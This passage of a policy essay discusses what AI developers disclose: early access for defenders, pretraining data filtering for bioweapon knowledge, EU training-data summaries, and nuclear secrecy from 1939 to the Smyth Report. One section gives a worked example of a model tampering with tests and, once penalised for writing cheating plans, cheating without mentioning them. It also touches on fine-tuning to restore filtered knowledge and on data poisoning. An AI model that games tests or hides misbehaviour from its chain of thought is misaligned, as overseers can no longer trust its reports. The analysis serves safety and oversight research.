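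A developer can avoid much of the loss by telling defenders first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in free use. For unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short code calculated from a text. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from the code, but when Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had them in April. The software developer Willison (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the industry needed time to prepare.

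The drawback is that the developer decides who counts as a defender. Small software companies and foreign governments outside the group got no early access, and they could not ask for it before the announcement. Enlarging the group would be fairer but would make a leak more likely.

Telling defenders first also works better for software than for other dangers. A few companies maintain the programs that billions of people use, so when Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, its customers are safer even if they never hear about it. No small group of companies can protect everyone from a model that takes over much of their work or is unusually good at changing their minds. People can prepare for those abilities only if they know about them, so the developer would have to warn the public.

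## Training data and reward signals: what outsiders need to judge safety

Two other training details bear more directly on safety than the compute figure Anthropic withheld for Mythos Preview. Removing material from the training data affects what a model knows, and the choice of what to reward during training affects whether the model's written reasoning is a good guide to its behaviour.

### How filtering removes dangerous knowledge

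Developers usually make a model safe after pre-training, by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the model, and anyone who has the weights can bring it out by fine-tuning (training the model a little further). Developers can also filter the pre-training data to try to keep that knowledge out from the start.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first flagged documents using a list of terms that another AI model had extracted from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then judge the flagged documents. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main pre-training data and 9.4% of the data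 for a shorter final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version that doesn't show the model the options together. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

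O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best methods applied after pre-training. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost under $150 even at $4 per chip-hour. The researchers think good data would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than compute, since producing the WMDP tests and their accompanying text cost more than $200,000.

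Filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. With token removal, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to using 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, which eases the worry that a model has to understand a danger to recognise it.

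These models are far smaller than frontier models, though. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. Larger models may also infer dangerous facts from harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which require no special knowledge.

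### How an evaluator can misread a test

Suppose an outside evaluator asks a new model about dangerous viruses and it answers badly. The model may know the answers but have learned to refuse, the developer may have filtered them out of the training data, or the model may be weak at biology. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning will probably restore the answers if the model has learned to refuse, but will do much less if the developer filtered the data. Giving a filtered model the right scientific paper may still be enough for it to answer well. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment did well when given the passage containing the answer.

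An evaluator who doesn't know about the filtering could therefore fine-tune the model, see little improvement and declare it safe, even though a user could get the answers by connecting the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a paper containing the answer may not need the model's help. That is true of simple facts, but less so of tasks that require combining many papers. None of the defences they tested worked against fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

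How the developer built the filter also matters. O'Brien and colleagues took their search terms from the text that accompanies WMDP, so their filter targeted the subjects the test covers. Because they disclosed this, readers can allow for it. If a developer did the same without disclosing it, an evaluator using WMDP might conclude that the model lacked dangerous knowledge in general, when it mostly lacked the knowledge the test covers.

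Several leading developers say that they filter pre-training data for harmful content. When O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025, none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, how, or how well the filtering worked. Even a short statement can help evaluators. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data among the things its developer removed, and says that future filtering will target individual harms. An evaluator can infer that Beam probably had no special filter for biological weapons, and should look for another explanation if the model scores poorly on WMDP, a benchmark that tests hazardous knowledge.

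### The European summary of training data

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers to summarize their training data using the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a database of the completed summaries, shows that developers must give the approximate amount of text, image, audio and video data, the date they stopped collecting it, and a yes or no for each category of source. They choose the amount from a few broad bands, which are too coarse to use in the formula for training compute.

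The template also covers which websites the developer's crawlers (programs that collect web pages) visited, what the crawlers are called, and how the developer removed illegal content. The last item is the most relevant to safety, but because most research on viruses is legal, a developer can answer it fully without saying whether it filtered out knowledge useful for biological weapons.

For the first year, the Commission had no power to fine anyone over the summaries. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported the results of a Mozilla-supported review of five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Four summaries passed, including one for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, which earned straight As. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. They found no summaries to assess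 from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They argue that well-funded companies can manage what small teams have managed. This is a good reply to complaints about paperwork, but a weaker one to complaints about trade secrets, because an open-source project has fewer to protect.

Enforcement led more companies to publish summaries. In summer 2026, Kieran Maynard found completed templates from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. Within a week of the Commission gaining its powers on 2 August, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had found 39 summaries, including some from all three of those companies (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). MiniMax was then the only Chinese developer with one. By early December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, including summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and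 ByteDance. The table shows the lab's grades for some of them, on a scale from A+ to F.

| Developer | Example of a model with a summary | Transparency | Usefulness | Example of a model without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ | None listed |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C | None listed |
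| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | C | D+ | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ | None listed |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ | None listed |

The tracker lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one. They include recent models from IBM and Writer, the two companies that disclosed the most about compute in the 2025 transparency index. The list is preliminary, and the researchers may have missed some summaries, which were often hard to find. The grading method also comes from Blankvoort and Pandit's published research, so the grades reflect the standards of people who want fuller disclosure.

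The lab's specific complaints are easier to check than its grades. As of August, no developer had said which websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a particular measure to filter illegal content. For safety, this vagueness is worse than the missing website names, because an evaluator can't tell whether the filter ran.

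### When disclosure misses its purpose

Better compliance would not necessarily make these summaries useful. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three fallacies in disclosure rules, each of which leaves a gap between what a law is meant to achieve and what it does achieve.

They call the first a specification gap, meaning that the law requires information that can't serve its stated aim. An author who wants to know whether a company trained on her book learns almost nothing from a statement that the data include copyrighted works. She needs a way to ask whether that book is in the dataset. Likewise, an auditor checking whether the data represent the population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset.

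Disclosure rules are poorly enforced when nobody checks what companies disclose. Shen and colleagues cite American nutrition labels as a warning. Random samples in 1994 showed that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators later stopped sampling at random. California's law on training data is similarly weak. It names no enforcement agency, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation.

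An accurate disclosure has no impact if readers can't understand it or have no better product to switch to. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits who can explain them to everyone else.

The European summary's main failure for judging dangerous capabilities is that its specification doesn't cover filtering for dangerous knowledge. The impact gap should be smaller for safety evaluators than for consumers, because evaluators are experts who must decide which tests to run, and a sentence about filtering could change that decision.

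Orr (2026) objects in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of a dataset's contents doesn't explain why the developer chose them. He also finds the lists vague. OpenAI's statement under the Californian law mentions public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, which could describe almost any leading model. The developer's reasons matter a great deal to people who want to contest its choices, but less to an evaluator, who can choose the right tests by knowing what the developer removed.

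### What access to LAION-5B made possible

Some problems come to light only when outsiders can examine the data. Researchers at Stanford University audited LAION-5B, a widely used public image dataset, and found thousands of instances of verified or suspected child sexual abuse material. Brodsky writes in *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’* that by then the dataset had circulated for years and companies had used it to train commercial image generators.

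A written summary would not have revealed this, because its writers would not have known what to report. Testing the finished image generators would also have been a poor substitute, since a model may never reproduce a particular image it was trained on. Openness eventually allowed an audit, but it did not prevent the harm. For years before the audit, anyone who downloaded the dataset could have used it to find the material. Giving a trusted auditor access before release would have offered the same chance of discovery with much less of that danger.

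Closed datasets could contain similar material without their owners knowing. The journalist Karen Hao told Brodsky that even OpenAI doesn't always know what is in its training data, because there is too much to check by hand. If she is right, a developer could honestly declare its data clean and be wrong. It would provide better evidence by reporting how it searched the data and how often the search missed known examples.

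### Why rewards for reasoning matter

In reinforcement learning, a grader is the program, person or AI model that assigns the reward. What the graders could see during training partly determines whether a developer can catch a model cheating by reading its chain of thought.

Suppose a model gets one point for code that passes a set of tests. It can solve the problem honestly, which works 30% of the time, or tamper with the tests, which always works. The developer notices plans to cheat in the model's chain of thought and starts deducting a point whenever one appears.

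| Behaviour | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward after it |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

Before the penalty for writing plans to cheat in the chain of thought, the model gained nothing by leaving them out. With the penalty, cheating without mentioning it earns the most reward. Training could still lead to honest work if the model almost never cheats without writing about it first, because unmentioned cheating would then rarely be rewarded. But in either case the plans disappear from the chain of thought, so the developer can't tell from reading it whether the cheating has stopped.

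Some rewards that depend on reasoning do not have this effect. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its chain of thought in one language, and concealing a plan would not obviously help the model earn that reward. Pressure to conceal can also arise without a grader. Before reinforcement learning, developers often give a model examples of reasoning to imitate. If they keep replacing the examples until the model stops writing about misbehaviour, they may teach it to leave misbehaviour out of its reasoning while it continues to misbehave.

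### What developers say about their graders

In 2025 the leading developers differed in what they disclosed about training against the chain of thought. OpenAI told METR that there had been "no direct training pressure" on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning, and METR published the assurance in its evaluation. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic included a section on whether the model's reasoning was faithful but didn't say whether it had trained against the chain of thought. It addressed that question in the card for Haiku 4.5 but not in the one for Opus 4.5. Google DeepMind had said nothing about it by the time Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. A developer can change its graders with every model, so outsiders can't assume that any of these statements holds for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

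OpenAI disclosed the most about GPT-5, but its wording left much unspecified. The word "direct" allows for indirect pressure, and OpenAI described the effect of training but not what the graders saw. A developer could penalise some feature of the reasoning for another purpose, never study the side effects, and truthfully say that it knew of no pressure to hide anything. Outsiders would learn more if developers disclosed which graders could read the chain of thought, in what share of the training, and what those graders rewarded.

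There is a strong case for publishing whether training discouraged a model from writing down deceptive plans, because much other safety evidence depends on it. When a company reports that it searched a model's reasoning and found no deception, readers need this information to interpret the result. Most companies that don't disclose it are probably secretive by habit, but a company with an embarrassing answer would also stay silent. Routine disclosure would remove the doubt, provided that critics don't treat a company that admits a problem more harshly than one that says nothing.

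Rivals would gain little from learning that no grader read the chain of thought. A detailed account of the rewards could reveal more, but a company could share it confidentially with an outside evaluator.

### The hazards of disclosure, and what a short statement avoids

Publishing the documents that a filter removed would be the most dangerous form of disclosure, because it would give attackers the kind of specialised text that O'Brien and colleagues consider hard to obtain. They released their models and filtering code but withheld the removed text as a precaution, even though it was only a fairly harmless substitute. Because their source data are public, someone might be able to reconstruct much of the removed text by running the filter again.

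Naming a broad category is much less risky, though not entirely safe. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Other researchers found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on those genomes could improve some of its potentially dangerous abilities. An attacker could learn from the disclosure what to add back, but anyone trying to misuse such a model would probably have thought of viruses already.

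Detailed disclosure could also help people who want to poison training data, which means planting text that teaches a model false information or a hidden behaviour. It would help them to know which obscure websites a developer relies on, when its crawlers visit, and which words or scores cause a filter to reject a page. Disclosing website names under the European template therefore carries a security risk as well as a commercial one. The security risk is small for very large sites, which a poisoner would guess anyway.

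Rivals would be most interested in the curation method, meaning the classifiers, their settings and the proportion of data from each source. Publishing the full method would reveal an algorithmic insight.

A short factual statement would avoid most of these hazards. For example, a developer could write that an automated filter removed about 5% of documents to exclude material on biological weapons. It could add that the filtered model scored no better than chance on a named test but could still answer when given relevant papers, and that no grader read the chain of thought except to check its language. Because the statement contains no removed text, website names or filter settings, a rival couldn't use it to rebuild the filter, and a poisoner wouldn't learn how to get past the filter. Attackers could learn from it that supplying the model with papers helps, but they would probably try that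 anyway.

The statement could still be false, and its claim about filtering is much easier for outsiders to check than its claim about graders. An evaluator could briefly fine-tune the model on a little relevant text, though this requires permission, which OpenAI did not give GPT-4's testers. If the model's score jumped within a few hundred steps, it probably had the knowledge all along, and the claim about filtering would be doubtful. The claim about graders has no comparable test, because a model that has stopped cheating and one that still cheats but has stopped writing about it can produce the same chain of thought. Checking that claim requires access to the training code and records.

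## Nuclear secrecy from 1939 to the Smyth Report

In August 1945, the US government also had to decide which facts to publish about a dangerous technology. It released a technical history of the atomic bomb within a week of destroying Hiroshima. Physicists had been arguing about nuclear secrecy since early 1939. Archives now show much of what each country hid and what its rivals already knew, but we don't yet have this information for AI.

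### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared such a discovery for years. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that as early as 1935 Szilard proposed sharing dangerous results only among nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. When he raised secrecy with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in January 1939, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it more cautious to assume it would work.

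On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled proposing that nobody publish on the subject if fission released neutrons. He told Joliot to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Weeks passed without one, so the French assumed he had given up. In March they published their finding that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same but had asked *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished, and that Joliot would have to join them eventually, because they could read his results while he could not read theirs.

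On 31 March, Szilard and his friends cabled a practical plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts. John Tate, the editor of Physical Review, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, knew of the plan. Leading British physicists and a rival team in Washington promised their support, and the main group yet to agree was the French.

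Joliot's team refused to join the pact to withhold publication. They believed in open science, and they doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, and an inaccurate American news release had led them to believe that the main result was already out. The official American account, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), mentions only a reason of this last kind, that an American journal had printed a letter before everyone had joined the agreement.

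On 22 April, Nature published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). According to Weart, this convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and two groups of German physicists wrote to theirs. Official research followed in both countries. Publication therefore sped up rival work in Nazi Germany, and it may have encouraged the Soviet programme too.

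Secrecy in 1939 might only have delayed nuclear research. Between June 1939 and February 1940, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a reactor was possible with a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. None of them published this. The discoveries that led most directly to the bomb came in the spring of 1940, when physicists were more willing to keep their findings secret. Weart attributes each of these discoveries to a single country. Americans found that carbon was a suitable moderator and that a reactor could make plutonium, and physicists in Britain found that enough uranium-235, the easily split form of uranium, could be isolated for a bomb.

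### The voluntary system of 1940

France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but American journals continued. The US government's uranium committee let physicists decide what to publish. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design, and in May 1940 he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. On 15 June, Physical Review published a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of that process. They had not connected their work with fission, and a system that relies on authors to withhold dangerous results fails when they don't recognise the danger.

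Protests from as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already asking editors to submit papers on fission to a committee. Smyth writes that editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who usually circulated them to five colleagues and then told the editors whether to publish. Nobody was legally obliged to take part. Smyth called the system very successful, and the fall of France had made it easier to accept. In return for their cooperation, Breit promised authors eventual publication with the original date. Many of the delayed papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, appeared in Physical Review in April 1946, according to APS News (2024).

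### The graphite measurement

Szilard's most famous success was keeping a measurement of graphite secret. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite, a form of carbon, a promising moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked too. German scientists later measured much higher absorption, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's result might have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research, attributes the German decision to an error by the physicist Walther Bothe.

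Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this account. They went back to the German reports and recalculated the measurements. Both sides measured how far neutrons travelled through graphite and then used the formula

absorption = 1 ÷ (3 × N² × S × L²)

Here N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, S is how readily each atom scatters neutrons, and L is the typical distance neutrons travel. In January 1941 Bothe measured a neutron absorption of 9.2 millibarns. He burned some of the graphite, measured the ash and subtracted 1.7 for impurities, which left 7.5 for pure carbon. The physicist Werner Heisenberg had calculated that a reactor would barely work at 3.0. Bothe's figure was far higher, and he concluded that graphite was unsuitable for a reactor using ordinary uranium. Another colleague had calculated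 a limit of 7.8 for a chain reaction. Bothe's 7.5 was slightly below that limit, but his margin of error of 1 extended past it.

The modern value for pure carbon is about 3.2. Part of Bothe's error came from S, for which he and the Americans both used a value about a fifth too low. The rest came mostly from boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons strongly. Some of the boron escapes when graphite burns, so it was missing from the ash he tested. Fermi had done the same ash test within two weeks of Bothe and was just as puzzled. Fermi's secret figure of 3.0 was close to the modern value, but Park and colleagues think this was almost certainly an accident. A repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

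German scientists already knew much of what they could have learned from the withheld figure. Heisenberg had predicted in 1939 that pure carbon's absorption would be 3.0, and Wilhelm Hanle found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. In February 1942 a German army review acknowledged the impurity but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. The best German graphite absorbed as much as if it contained 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 for the best American graphite. The Americans had found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and used wartime powers to take over the largest manufacturer's production. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in 1940 and was short of coke even for steel.

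Publication in 1940 could still have led Bothe to suspect his sample and prompted an earlier search for purer graphite, but that search would have met the same shortage. Secrecy inside the German project may have done more harm. The army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. With that result and the better value for S that he adopted in 1944, he could have calculated about 5.0 for pure carbon. A wider explanation also makes graphite less important. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, the historian Mark Walker showed that Germany had no equivalent of the American bomb programme because officials and scientists believed that nobody could build a bomb in time for the war.

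### What silence told Flerov, and what spies added

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed in early 1942 that recent American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission. He concluded that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging a Soviet effort and complaining that officials had ignored his earlier letters. TIME even reported the censorship and noted that Physical Review now appeared once a month instead of twice.

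The lack of publications revealed that foreign governments were interested, but it revealed no methods. Its effect on Soviet policy is harder to establish. Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, cites Igor Golovin, a veteran of the Soviet project, who thought Flerov's letter may have played some role but said it was not clear what had changed the government's mind. Stalin summoned four leading scientists only in November 1942, to ask how seriously to take information he already had. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says that Flerov returned from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Published papers had also alerted Soviet scientists. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, relied mostly on foreign research when he told the defence minister that a chain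 reaction was possible.

Flerov could draw his conclusion because physicists normally published, which made their silence noticeable. To avoid alerting him, the censors would have had to make sure harmless papers on fission kept appearing. AI developers now withhold so much that a rival learns little from one more omission, but a company that regularly published on a method and then stopped could likewise reveal its interest in it.

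Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence details that it couldn't have inferred from American silence. He described the plutonium design, and the first Soviet bomb followed it closely. American secrecy therefore kept the design from American citizens but not from the Soviet government, and theft from AI laboratories could have the same result. Stolen information can also mislead. Pais remembered Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, hoping that Fuchs had told the Russians all he knew about early ideas for the hydrogen bomb, because those ideas would set them back several years.

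### Why the government published the Smyth Report

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, had the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth prepare an official account before the first bomb was dropped. The army released it two or three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* dates the release to 11 August 1945, while the Nuclear Museum dates it to 12 August.

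Quist counts the two bombings as the first acts of declassification. Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb worked, and Nagasaki showed that a bomb could use plutonium instead of uranium. Journalists and physicists would try to work out the rest, and hundreds of scientists who had worked on the project would want to talk. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, published in Physics Today, that the Smyth Report was meant to satisfy outsiders' curiosity and show insiders how much they could safely say. Smyth himself had a more democratic purpose, writing for scientists and engineers who could explain the bomb to their fellow citizens.

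The decision to release the Smyth Report was close, and it worried Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. His diary for 1 August, reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), describes a long debate. He put off his decision until the next day and admitted that Groves's support for release had influenced him. President Truman gave the final approval, and the British also agreed.

### The rules for inclusion, and what they left out

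Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, drew up three pairs of conditions, which Quist quotes in full.

| Group | One condition | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| I | Readers need the information to understand the project as a whole | It is of real scientific interest and would help American scientists |
| II | Competent scientists generally know it already | They could deduce or guess it from existing knowledge and the project's success |
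| III | It has no real bearing on making atomic bombs | Fifteen scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a good college laboratory within a year |

Groups II and III concern how much secrecy would still achieve. The second condition in group II takes into account that knowing the project succeeded is itself a clue. The second condition in group III is based on the work a rival would need to rediscover a secret, and it specifies the team size, equipment and time.

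The rules are ambiguous. Quist reads them as requiring one condition from each group, but the text he quotes joins II and III with "or". Suppose a fact had a bearing on the bomb and nobody could guess it, but a college laboratory could discover it in a year. Smyth had to leave it out on Quist's reading, but on the literal reading he could include it if it was important enough.

Smyth left out how to build the bomb itself and barely mentioned the chemistry of plutonium, which had been central to the work. In his preface he acknowledged that secrecy had affected the emphasis as well as the details. An article in Princeton's alumni magazine later called the report a "misinformation coup". Von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, replied that the report's stated purpose was to publish the pertinent science that security allowed. He is right that the report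 wasn't misinformation, but selective facts can still mislead, as DeepSeek's published training cost did. Because the report omitted most of the chemistry, readers could easily have thought the bomb was mainly an achievement of physics.

### How Soviet scientists read it

One sentence in the August version disclosed a problem at Hanford, the site in Washington State where reactors made plutonium. Some fission products absorb neutrons and can stall a reactor, an effect known as poisoning. Smyth wrote that unforeseen poisoning had very nearly prevented the reactors from operating. Groves had considered the subject a borderline case. Princeton University Press omitted the sentence from the new edition it published in September.

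Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, yet their version contained the missing sentence word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish, who examined the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet expert had studied the report in great detail. Removing the sentence did no good and may have done harm, because anyone who compared the editions could see which fact the Americans regretted publishing. Knowing about poisoning in advance would help a rival allow for it in a reactor's design. It is unknown whether the sentence saved Soviet engineers any time, since they may have learned of the problem from spies.

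The Soviet government printed the translation for general readers as well. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled reading it in a labour camp and lecturing on it to fellow prisoners in a Moscow jail. One of them, an eminent biologist who knew nothing of the bomb, filled in some of the parts Solzhenitsyn had forgotten or misunderstood. American outsiders could also go beyond the text. Physics Today describes physicists in Pennsylvania who extrapolated from the report.

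### The arguments about release

Groves guarded the engineering details but thought it was pointless to hide which methods of making bomb material had worked, because newspapers would soon reveal them. Critics argued that a country starting from nothing most needs to know which methods are worth pursuing, and will discover the details as it goes along. They had a point, because a programme that knows which methods worked can avoid spending years and building factories on the others. But the Smyth Report could not save the Soviet government much exploration if its spies had already told it which methods worked.

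Many of the project's scientists opposed secrecy altogether. According to *Is Secrecy Worth It?*, swansont's blog post about Wellerstein's article, the founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". They argued that Soviet physicists could discover the same facts of nature, so secrecy would at best slow them slightly.

Quist quotes a committee of seven scientists under Tolman, who wrote in November 1945 that there were probably good reasons to keep close control of much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years. But they thought this would harm American science and so weaken the country disastrously after perhaps twenty years. Their criteria for releasing information included whether it would advance science and whether it was already widely known. They considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret"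 as a criterion but decided against it. Their reasons for withholding information included possible damage to the government's patents.

Wellerstein sees the Smyth Report as a compromise between openness and secrecy, according to the Nuclear Museum. D'Agostino (2021) quotes him describing nuclear secrecy as "a bundle of many different ideas, desires, fears, hopes, activities" and institutional relationships that changed over time. It is therefore hard to draw one verdict from the case. The voluntary censorship of 1940 and the rules of 1945 had different purposes, so the success or failure of one is weak evidence about the other.

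### How far the comparison with AI holds

Materials limited nuclear bomb programs more than knowledge did. Germany lacked pure graphite, and the Soviet Union was short of plutonium even with Fuchs's help. In Golovin's account, when Stalin asked in 1949 how many more bomb charges existed, the head of the project told him that the charge in front of him held all the plutonium they had. Chips similarly limit the training of frontier models, so a published recipe helps only those who have enough of them. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, whereas new ideas did not keep reducing the plutonium needed for a bomb in a comparable way. Anyone can also copy a finished model's weights at almost no cost. Withholding knowledge could therefore matter more in AI, at least where that knowledge reduces the need for chips.

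Far more groups can use AI research. In early 1939, only the French and Columbia teams were doing the crucial neutron experiment. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 12 developers with models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and many smaller teams can use a published method on a modest scale. Researchers can also post their work online without going through an editor like Tate. Szilard's plan would therefore be much harder to carry out today, but AI companies have less need of it because they can gain commercially from secrecy, whereas his colleagues risked losing credit and funding if they kept quiet. The failure of 1939 is poor evidence that secrecy among AI companies will fail, though it does show that a safety agreement can achieve little without its last important member.

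The US government decided what Smyth could publish, under written rules and with the president's approval. AI companies mostly decide for themselves and don't publish rules for which facts they will release. The government was not a neutral judge either, since Groves was deciding what to reveal about his own project and Tolman's committee gave weight to patents. But the government had to consider the benefit to science and public understanding, which a company can ignore. Reviewers could also use the rules to give reasons for a particular omission. When a company cites "safety" for everything it withholds, outsiders have no specific reasons to examine.

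The public had no chance to debate the bomb before Hiroshima. Smyth records that from late 1941 President Roosevelt confined discussion of general policy to six people, including himself. After the report appeared, citizens and members of Congress could discuss the control of atomic energy with a fair idea of how the project had worked, without needing to know the chemistry of plutonium. In 1946 Congress passed a law that moved control from the army to a civilian commission. This history supports publishing the broad facts of AI development while keeping methods secret, but the report came too late to inform any debate about building or using the bomb.

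The comparison is weakest on this last point, because the bomb's power was obvious to everyone after Hiroshima, whatever Smyth left out, while an AI company can keep a powerful model to itself. People also use AI models every day, often for advice or work that matters to them, whereas hardly anyone outside the government handled a bomb or ran a reactor. To judge whether a model is safe for them, evaluators may need facts about its training data and rewards that have no counterpart in the Smyth Report.

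## Outside evaluators, delay and coarse figures: disclosure short of publication

An AI developer has options between publishing a fact and withholding it, which were the only two choices under the rules Smyth followed in 1945. It can show a fact to an outsider who reports only conclusions, publish the fact after a delay, give a range instead of an exact figure, or prove a claim without revealing the evidence behind it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, and a public dispute followed over what those evaluators could see and publish.

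### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within a company for weeks or months. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said they would have roughly an employee's access, so they could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Amodei said they should also have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reported. On 12 September Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and days later the company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

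OpenAI's written principles were more guarded. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that developers would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could request redactions. The principles do cover some of the training details most relevant to safety, since OpenAI wants assessors to examine whether its training methods reward deception or getting around restrictions.

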